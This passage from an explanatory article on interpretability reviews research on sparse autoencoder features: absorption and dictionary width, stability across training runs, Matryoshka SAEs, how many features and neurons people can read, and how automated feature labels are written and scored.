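By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE was also especially bad at reconstructing text where this feature fires, so small dictionaries do miss some features. The remaining features in the larger SAE mostly represented information the smaller one already captured, but more sparsely. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once, as a "blue square" feature would resemble separate features for "blue" and "square".

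Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a large SAE to see whether its features could be broken down further. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used an average of about four to describe each of the original 49,152. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

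Absorption would predict the capital E in the Einstein feature, since a feature for a specific word takes over the direction for its first letter. Other parts are odder, such as the Californian cities in the feature for the Android operating system. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists may lie in the rest. A meta-SAE is also trained for sparsity like any other SAE, so its parts aren't necessarily the model's basic units. Still, the result shows that a feature with a simple label can combine several parts.

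Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several widths for each task. Someone who wants to suppress all punctuation needs a general feature, while someone who studies commas needs a specific one. Both "comma" and "punctuation" are reasonable concepts, so anyone counting the concepts in a layer would have to choose between them or include both.

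### Do two training runs find the same features?

Even at a fixed width, the dictionary an SAE learns depends on the random seed used to start training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,000 trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

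Many of the unshared features were readable. One had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where the feature fired. The most similar feature in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Shared features had better labels on average, but a single run evidently misses many readable features.

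Overlap fell as dictionaries got wider or had more active features, and it rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs trained with the L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Designs also differ in which concepts they keep separate. In the tests on Gemma, hedging appeared to be greater in BatchTopK SAEs than in L1 SAEs, possibly because the L1 penalty discourages some mixing of positively correlated concepts.

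*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement between training runs than there was among the SAEs trained on Pythia. Across 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, the average feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Part of the difference comes from a looser test, which compared only decoder directions. The GPT-2 dictionaries were also half as wide as the Pythia ones, and narrower dictionaries agree more.

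Most features in this study reappeared almost always, while a smaller, unstable group almost never did. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely they fire. Labels for unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

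However, the unstable features together covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they weren't simply noise. Two runs might describe the same plane with different axes, such as north and east in one and north-east and north-west in the other. In that case, neither run's individual features are the right ones to label, just as no single feature represents a circle of weekdays. This evidence is fairly weak, though, because the shared region has an effective size of around 60% of the activation's dimensions.

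More training data makes individual features more repeatable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared each with a version trained on 500 million tokens. Using the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose, they found these shares of matching features:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 penalty |
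| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction at 25 million tokens was already close to that of the 500-million-token version. A good reconstruction score is therefore very weak evidence about whether another run would find the same features. More data alone is also unlikely to make runs find the same features, since the SAEs that shared only 42% of their features had trained on 8 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues also found that more data did not consistently reduce absorption.

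### Matryoshka SAEs and what they cost

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 65,536 features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on through five nested levels. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from all five levels.

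Suppose that "starts with S" is in the innermost group and "snake" is not. If "starts with S" fires on "snake", the inner group reconstructs s but misses n, for a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the inner group misses both, for an error of 2. Not firing on "snake" now adds 1 to the inner group's error, which can outweigh the reduction in the sparsity penalty.

Bussmann and colleagues compared their Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 40. On the first-letter test, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE, and needed one feature per letter instead of three. Scores for automatically written labels were about the same. But the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

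The inner levels also have a less visible drawback, which is that they hedge because they are narrow dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried giving them less weight in the loss. For a general concept and its special cases, hedging adds some of the special case to the general feature's encoder direction, while absorption subtracts some. With the right weight, the two effects roughly cancel.

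Weighting the levels to cancel the two errors worked almost perfectly in a toy model. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each level about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger level beat both the ordinary and the Matryoshka design on several benchmarks, though not on a test of removing spurious correlations. A single set of weights can't cancel both errors for every feature, because the right balance varies between groups of concepts.

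*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nesting in Matryoshka training keeps the early features general but doesn't guarantee that the same useful features recur across runs or sparsity levels. Gerasimov and colleagues addressed this more directly by pooling features from many runs and building a new SAE from the ones that recur most. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as a standard one, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

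## What share of features can people read?

People can read about half the features of one SAE, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Three experts classified all 16,384 features of an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B and judged 45% to 51% of them well explained. Other studies, some on neurons, report figures from under 2% to about 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

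The share of readable features depends on how strictly raters define "readable". For example, the label of the Arabic-script feature from 2023 fits strong activations far better than weak ones. A rater who looks at strong activations would call the feature readable, while one who wants the label to cover every activation would not. The share also depends on which features researchers sample and whether rare features count as much as frequent ones.

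### What the early ratings counted

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had a person rate features and neurons from their one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The rater scored different ranges of a feature's activation strength separately. The median range scored 12, which meant that the rater had a confident, specific and consistent hypothesis that also fitted the words the feature promotes. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis. These medians compare features and neurons by the same standard, but they don't give the percentage of features that are readable.

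OpenAI's best-known figure from 2023 is much lower, but it covers neurons in GPT-2 XL rather than SAE features. A language model wrote descriptions of the neurons, and an automated test scored how well each description predicted the neuron's activations. By the most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. This figure also depends on how good the language model was at writing descriptions.

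The features that Templeton and colleagues reported in 2024 don't show what share of features people can read, because they weren't a representative sample. Kim and colleagues point out that manual checks in SAE research have typically covered around a hundred features. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points when half the features are readable.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

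Kim and colleagues tried to label every feature in an SAE from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, they ranked its activations by strength and took five passages from each quarter, 20 in all, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones. Three language models each wrote a label, and automated tests scored how well each label separated activating text from random text.

The experts had one to three years of experience in interpretability research, and each spent about two hours classifying features. They started with pairs of features that had similar decoder directions and marked the pairs that split one concept arbitrarily. In one pair, one feature fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the other fired on "state". Both labels were accurate, and an expert could see the problem only by reading them side by side.

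The experts then checked whether the labels for each remaining feature matched all of its examples. If they didn't, the experts had to say whether the labels had missed a pattern (in spelling or in context) or the examples were a mixture with no pattern.

Nobody can do this by hand for 16,384 features in two hours. Each expert classified a small number, and a simple machine-learning classifier extended those judgements to the rest. These are the final totals:

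| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Fires on mixed examples | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Labels missed a spelling pattern | 0.4% | 7% | 5% |
| Labels missed the context | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Splits a concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Mixed examples account for 84% to 89% of the failures. If that is right, better labels would make only another 5% to 9% of the features readable, and most of the unreadable ones would need a better SAE.

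The agreement between the experts is less reassuring than it looks, because the classifier assigned nearly all the final categories. Each expert gave 138 to 168 labels by hand, counting intermediate steps, and only 85 to 106 features, well under 1% of the dictionary, reached a final category that way.

The hand labels also give different results. If we exclude the arbitrary splits, which the tool specifically searched for, 58% to 66% of the features that experts classified by hand were well explained and 26% to 29% fired on mixed examples. These aren't good estimates for the whole dictionary either, because the tool selected typical cases first and then cases that were difficult for the classifier. But the share of mixed features rose from under 30% to about 45% once the classifier labeled the rest, so the result depends heavily on that step.

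One of the tool's settings may also have pushed the result towards half. By default, the tool sent every feature with an average label score below 0.35 straight to the last step, where the classifier could choose only between kinds of failure. An expert could move such a feature out of that step by hand or change the cutoff. Kim and colleagues chose 0.35 partly because it divided the features roughly evenly, which made a figure near 50% more likely for any expert who kept the default.

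To check the labels, one of the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to help reclassify the 233 features that at least one expert had classified by hand. Kim and colleagues then compared the two sets of labels using macro-F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of its features that received the right label with the share of its labels that were right. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

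| Labels | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Automated scores, with no human judgement | 0.36 |
| One expert, hand and classifier labels together | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert, hand labels only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert, classifier labels only | 0.23–0.29 |
| All three experts pooled | 0.62 |

Each of the 233 features has a hand label from at least one expert, so the pooled score measures hand labels. Although pooling the experts seems to fix most of the problem, the score is almost no evidence about the other 16,151 features, which no expert classified by hand.

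However, the classifier may be better than its scores suggest. The 233 features include many that the tool selected because they were ambiguous, and the two categories for missed patterns contain only 16 and 11 of them, so a few mistakes there lower the scores a lot. The hand labels were also imperfect. The experts disagreed mainly about how strict to be with features that fell between well explained and mixed, and the headline figure depends on that distinction.

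I would therefore treat 45% to 51% as a rough indication.

The finding that many features fire on mixed examples is more reliable, because all three experts reached it. Automated scores alone would have hidden it, since they identified only 10% of the mixed features in the reference set and rated 58% of them as well explained. The experts' labels, including the classifier's, identified 67% to 87% of them.

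A reader may call a feature "mixed" because they missed its pattern. One expert saw the suggested label "missing" for feature 10361, found few matches and rejected it. On a second look, the expert noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the label. Kim and colleagues count this as a possible bias, because the expert had read the suggestion before the examples. They also acknowledge that features best described by their outputs may need a separate category. The features that adjust the model's confidence might belong there.

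### Are the most active features harder to read?

DECODE counts every feature once. Zhang and Wang instead asked whether readability varies with how much a feature contributes. They define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

ρᵢ = aᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼ

If three features fire on an input at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. Zhang and Wang averaged each feature's dominance over many inputs, divided each dictionary into quarters from most to least dominant, and sampled features from each quarter. They tested more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs.

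Their test is called Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME). A language model labels a feature after seeing text that strongly activates it. A language model judge then gets the label and three new texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and has to rank the texts by how strongly they activate the feature. An answer counts only if the whole order is right, so random guessing would succeed one time in six.

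The ranking is meant to catch errors that a yes-or-no test can miss. Suppose a feature fires on Socrates and on Los Angeles, but on only 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text may contain neither, and the label "Socrates" then gets a perfect score for correctly predicting that the feature never fires in that sample. Zhang and Wang also tested 80 artificial features, pairing each correct description with one that swapped high and middle activation strengths. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

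On average, the judge ranked 61.8% of the triples correctly for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is statistically clear but small, and it appeared in 65% of the SAEs. It also varied by design:

| Design | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter | Most dominant minus the other three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 69.9% | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.6% | −5.1 |
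| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 66.5% | −4.0 |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | 72.3% | −3.2 |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | 62.1% | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8% | 60.6% | +1.7 |

P-anneal SAEs change the form of the sparsity penalty during training, and Gated SAEs compute whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires. The differences for JumpReLU and Gated SAEs were not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang suspect that their training settings left these two designs with too many active features. In experiments on synthetic data, where they controlled sparsity directly, JumpReLU had the largest gap, so the lack of significance may have little to do with the design.

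The average gap persisted when the researchers allowed longer labels, compared features that fire about equally often, or changed the language models that wrote and judged the labels. The main tests covered models with at most 2.7 billion parameters, but the gap also appeared in smaller tests on models with up to 32 billion.

These percentages are average label scores, not shares of readable features. A score of 62% could mean that every feature has a mediocre label, or that some labels are excellent and others useless. But the average across all four quarters, about 63.5%, does set a minimum for the share of features whose labels beat guessing. Even if all those labels had perfect scores, at least 56% of features would need one to produce that average. The real share must be higher, since many labels are imperfect. A threshold of "better than chance" therefore gives a larger readable share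 than DECODE's requirement that a label match all the examples.

### Half the features, a third of the activation

Weighting can matter, as an invented dictionary of 100 features shows. Ten of the features carry 60% of the activation and the other 90 carry 40%, divided equally within each group.

| | Features | Readable features | Share of activation | Activation carried by readable features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
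| Dominant | 10 | 2 | 60% | 12% |
| Other | 90 | 48 | 40% | 21% |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100% | 33% |

Half the features are readable, but they account for only a third of the activation. Someone using the labels to explain what the SAE does on a typical passage would have no good description of the other two-thirds.

The example exaggerates the difference that Zhang and Wang measured. The gap in their ranking test was 2.3 percentage points. If the readable share were that much lower in the most dominant quarter of features than in the rest, a dictionary with 50% readable features would still have 48.5% of its activation in readable ones, even with 90% of the activation in that quarter.

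A quarter of a dictionary is thousands of features, though, and the most active few could be much less readable than average. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang studied, which mostly had between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation, and for more than 30% in some SAEs. If none of those ten were readable and the readable half of the remaining features accounted for half of the remaining activation, the weighted share would be 46% in the median case and under 35% in the extreme ones. This concern is plausible because Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features they studied.

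Making an SAE sparser may worsen the concentration. Sparser SAEs tended to have more dominant features in every family that Zhang and Wang tested, so training for sparsity leaves fewer features to read on each input but makes each mistake about a dominant feature more serious.

### Are 90% of neurons readable?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata renewed the argument about whether dictionaries are needed at all with a much higher figure. His essay for the AI company Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata called the audits behind these estimates preliminary.

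A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. So a neuron that does one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles. If clean poles were distributed independently, a 90% rate of clean poles would mean that both poles are clean in 81% of neurons.

The blogger thezvi called the new work solid but objected that the jump from OpenAI's 1.7% to 90% was not like-for-like, because the model, the tools and the definition of success had all changed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a comparison that at least keeps the model the same. Cammarata, who also started the OpenAI project, went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, with a sampling error of only about 4 percentage points either way.

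Newer models therefore can't explain most of the increase. Better tools probably explain some of it, and a looser standard might too, because a neuron can have one main meaning even if its description predicts its activations badly. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda. One neuron in the essay first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as a single job that expanded, but a rater who wanted one rule for when the neuron fires might count two.

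A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated inputs can make sense once its outputs are examined. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that acts on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view of what neurons do, but it doesn't show that a person could predict when neurons will fire.

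Weak activations cause the same difficulty for neurons as for the Arabic feature. Cammarata's Titanic neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how far down the activation range one looks, and estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, based on small samples judged by strong activations.

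Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if the model hardly uses them. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of those neurons on each token raised the model's prediction loss by just 2.9%.

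Other models depend on a larger share of their neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 open models and measured what share of its neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% in Goodfire's test. Reading only the strongest 8% of activations in those models would therefore leave out more of what they use.

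Tigges and colleagues also tested their neuron descriptions directly. A language model given the descriptions could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a related subject. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Goodfire's 90% for neuron poles and DECODE's 45% to 51% for SAE features were measured by different rules, so they don't show that neurons are easier to read. DECODE required a label to fit weak activations as well as strong ones, while Goodfire's audit allowed related offshoots and gave weak activations less weight. When Bricken and colleagues rated neurons and features on the same scale, the features scored much higher, but that was in a one-layer model. A fair comparison in a large modern model would need the same raters to apply the same rule to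 both.

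## How are feature labels written and scored?

A language model usually writes a feature's label after reading text on which the feature fires. A second language model, the judge, then uses the label to predict where the feature fires in other text, and the score measures how often the judge is right. OpenAI introduced this approach for neurons in 2023, and SAE researchers adopted it because millions of features are too many to label by hand. The score also depends on which test text the researchers choose and how they question the judge, and either can make a poor label look good.

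### From activations to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built a widely used open-source version of the pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of general text, in chunks of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature fired. The choice of text affects how many features fire at all. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, an average of 15% per layer never fired on this sample, but only 1% never fired on text closer to the SAE's training data.

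For each feature, the pipeline picks 40 passages of 32 tokens and marks the tokens on which the feature fires and how strongly it fires on each. Llama 3.1 70B reads the passages and writes a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.

The label can change a lot depending on which 40 passages the model is given. For one feature, a label written from only the strongest activations described the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. When the passages came from the whole range of strengths, the label also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the judge's accuracy at picking out passages where the feature fired rose from 74% to 93%.

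For another feature, the wider sample made the label worse. The passages that activated the feature most strongly were about food, often leftovers, and a label that described them scored 89%. When the model saw passages of every activation strength, it wrote a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 54%. The wider sample still gave better scores on average. The choice of labeller mattered less, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored about the same as Llama's, and both were similar to a person's.

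The last step tests the label on passages that should be new to the labeller. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages where the feature fires, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it doesn't. But *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that the current version of this pipeline's code draws the labelling and test passages with the same random seed. As a result, 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature that Chen checked had also gone to the labeller.

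### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and embedding scores

In simulation scoring, OpenAI's original method, the judge reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on only a few passages. Most of these are chosen because the feature fires there, which makes it hard to detect labels that are too broad.

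In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI gave the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" would score well in a test on passages where the feature fires, because the feature fires on "stop" in all of them. But the label also covers text like "bus stop", where the feature doesn't fire, and such a test would rarely include that text. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses every "won't stop".

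Detection is a simpler task in which the judge decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. The test includes passages where it doesn't. The judge never has to find the right token, so a label that describes the topic of a passage could score well even if the feature fires only on the commas in passages about that topic.

In fuzzing, the pipeline highlights some tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether they fit the label. A label can score well even if it is vague about context. One label in the study by Paulo and colleagues described verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge recognised highlighted words like "is", but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The highlighting also makes the judge's task easier. A label for web links with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation,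 where the judge had to work out without highlights which part of the link would activate the feature.

Embedding scoring uses a small model instead of a judge. The model turns the label and the passages into vectors, as a search engine does with a query and documents. The score is the probability that a passage where the feature fires lies closer to the label than a passage where it doesn't. This method is fast, but it captures what a passage is about better than which words it contains. For example, a label for conjunctions and words like "plus" scored 0.73 on simulation and 0.43 on embedding.

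Across 800 labels, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores, 0.44 with detection scores and 0.28 with embedding scores. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score. Of the four, only simulation tests whether a label predicts how strongly a feature fires. The DAME ranking test also does this.

### Why a label can score 92.5% and still be wrong 98% of the time

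Some tests report plain accuracy, which can give a useless label a high score. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) tests each label on 14 passages: ten random ones and four chosen because they activate the feature. If the feature fires on none of the random passages, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the judge's accuracy on firing passages and its accuracy on non-firing passages, so the same judge would score 50%.

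However, balanced accuracy gives firing and non-firing examples equal weight, even though most features are rare. Suppose a feature fires on 1 token in 1,000, and its label matches 90% of those tokens and 5% of all others. The balanced accuracy is (90% + 95%) / 2 = 92.5%. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the label does this:

| | Tokens | Tokens the label matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature fires | 1,000 | 900 |
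| Feature doesn't fire | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,850 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 matches, or 1.8%, are right. On a test with 100 firing and 100 non-firing examples, the same label would match 90 of the firing examples and 5 of the others, so about 95% of its matches would be right.

This example is realistic, since Paulo and colleagues report that most features fire on less than 0.1% of their text. Half of the label's matches would be right if it matched only 0.09% of the tokens where the feature doesn't fire. The label would then be much better, but its balanced accuracy would rise only from 92.5% to 95%.

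A test with 100 non-firing examples can't measure an error rate as small as 1%. A label that wrongly matches 1% of non-firing tokens has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on the 100 examples, even though only 8% of its matches in ordinary text would be right.

More non-firing examples would help, as would harder ones. Random passages rarely contain the word "stop", so they can't show that a label for "stop" is too broad. EleutherAI suggested using passages on which features with similar decoder directions fire. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe collision tests, which check whether a label fits unrelated features equally well.

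### Can a feature be tested without a label?

A low score might mean that the feature is unreadable or just that its label is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoided this ambiguity with an intruder test, which uses no labels. The judge sees four passages where a feature fires at similar strengths and one where it doesn't fire, and has to pick the odd one out. All five passages have highlighted tokens, but the ones in the intruder are chosen at random. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

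They tried this on 56 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M, acting as the human judges. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

In a second version, the feature fires in all five passages but much more strongly or weakly in one. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked the weak one as the intruder 51% of the time. If a feature stood for a single concept that is either present or absent, strong and weak examples would look alike and the model could only guess. This is more evidence that a label based on strong activations may not fit weak ones.

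The intruder test shows that a feature's examples have something in common, but not what it is. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied the test to a model that predicts protein structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the intruder in 34.3% of 5,640 trials. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted found it in 36.3%, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with Claude as the judge also passed with the rule. A shared amino acid is a real pattern, but to test whether a feature tracks an amino acid's role in the protein, the intruder would need to have the same amino acid highlighted.

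Jedryszek and Crook also wrote labels for these 17 features and checked them against protein databases. Every claim about amino acids held up, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about biological context did. When they raised the limit on the judge's answer in the intruder test from 16 tokens to 512, the judge's accuracy on features with a known answer rose from 17% to 97%.

### Labels based on what a feature does

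All the scores so far test what activates a feature. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, instead wrote labels from a feature's effect on the model's output, which they measured in two ways. VocabProj multiplies the decoder direction by the model's output weights to see which tokens the feature promotes. TokenChange boosts the feature while the model runs on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' logits change most. GPT-4o mini then turns either list of tokens into a label.

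Labels that describe how a feature affects the model's output need a different test from labels that describe what activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had the model write text while they boosted the labeled feature, and again while they boosted each of two other features. A judge read the label and had to pick the matching set of texts, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, labels based on activating text passed 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange, which are both output-based methods. Labels based on activating text did better at predicting what activates the feature.

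Labels did better on both tests when they were written from both the text that activates a feature and the words it promotes. For example, one feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Neither observation describes the feature well alone, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

Output-based labels can also help find text that activates a feature. Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features and their labels, had listed some features of Gemma 2 2B as dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took a sample of these features and wrote prompts based on what they promoted. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled features on the residual stream, but only 9% of those on the MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts contained a single ordinary token, so these features had seemed dead only because the original text sample lacked the right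 words.

Output-based labels describe only effects that show up as particular tokens, so they work badly for features that track position, for example. The output test is also noisy, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge.

### Labels refined by an agent

One way to test a label is to write new sentences and see whether the feature fires. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates this with an agent that reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four hypotheses about what activates it. For each hypothesis, the agent writes text that should activate the feature, measures whether it does, then accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis or tries different text. It can accept several hypotheses if the feature has several triggers.

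One feature in Qwen3-4B had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", and the feature didn't fire. It turned out to detect the ending of "can't". Someone who read only the top examples could easily miss this, because they would all fit the broader label.

Han and colleagues compared their agent's labels with Neuronpedia's on ten features from each of 12 layers across three models. When a language model wrote new text from the labels, the text activated the feature at an average success rate of 0.59 for the agent's labels and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's. The gain was much smaller when the task was to predict activations on existing text (0.71 against 0.64). The larger gain on the first test is unsurprising, because the agent refines its labels in a very similar way, by writing text and checking whether it activates the feature.

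In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the harder task of describing what activates a feature, what the feature promotes and how the two are connected. The input test includes near misses that should not activate the feature, and a label passes only if it is at least 80% accurate on both the positive examples and the near misses. On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, the agent's input labels had a combined score of 91%, compared with 78% for SAGE, and its output labels scored 67%, compared with 28% for TokenChange.

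Of the 215 features whose input and output labels both passed, 71% had two labels with different meanings. The labels were usually still related. For example, one feature fires on text about tourism and promotes place names like "Malibu" and "Kauai". In 7% of cases the labels had no evident connection, as with a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British English words such as "whilst".

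It may eventually be possible to label features without examples of the text that activates them. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write a label from only a feature's decoder direction. On unseen features sampled from across the dictionary, the best version's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 52% to 56% of the time, but agreement fell to about a quarter near the end of the same model. The comparison used only features with good existing labels, which came from activating text, so it doesn't show how well the method works on hard cases.

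### Scoring labels without reading them

In October 2026, Chen showed that some tests reveal their own answers. The study used 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. In each run, the judge saw 20 passages where the feature fires and five where it doesn't, with some tokens highlighted in each passage.

Nearly all the firing passages were 17 tokens long and cut around the strongest activation, which fell on the ninth token 91% of the time. The ninth token was therefore highlighted in almost all of these passages and almost none of the others. Chen tested a rule that accepts a passage if its ninth token is highlighted, regardless of the label or the words. Its balanced accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models given the labels.

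Neuronpedia hadn't stored which tokens it highlighted, so Chen reconstructed them from the code and had to infer which version was in use. If the highlights in the non-firing passages were placed at random instead, the rule would score 88.0%. A second rule only counts the highlighted tokens, so it doesn't depend on their positions. It scored 96.9%, because non-firing passages had more highlighted tokens (3.6 on average, compared with 1.9).

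The clue that gives away the answer differs between pipelines. In newer Neuronpedia runs on Gemma 2 2B, the strongest activation can be anywhere in the passage, so the position rule scored only 55%, but the counting rule scored 98%. The current version of the pipeline by Paulo and colleagues highlights one fixed position in every non-firing passage, and a rule based on that position scored 98%. SAEBench shows its passages without highlights, so neither rule can work there.

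OpenAI's simulation data for neurons has a similar problem, because it lists each neuron's five most activating passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else correlated at 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

The study shows that a score of 84% on these tests is not in itself evidence that a label is good, but it doesn't show that the judges used shortcuts. GPT-4 didn't have the order of the passages. In the GPT-2 runs, Chen looked for cases where the position rule gives the wrong answer. Three language models accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the 11 firing passages without a highlighted ninth token, and all three rejected the five non-firing passages that had one. These are very few cases, and Chen couldn't rule out that the judges used the number of highlights.

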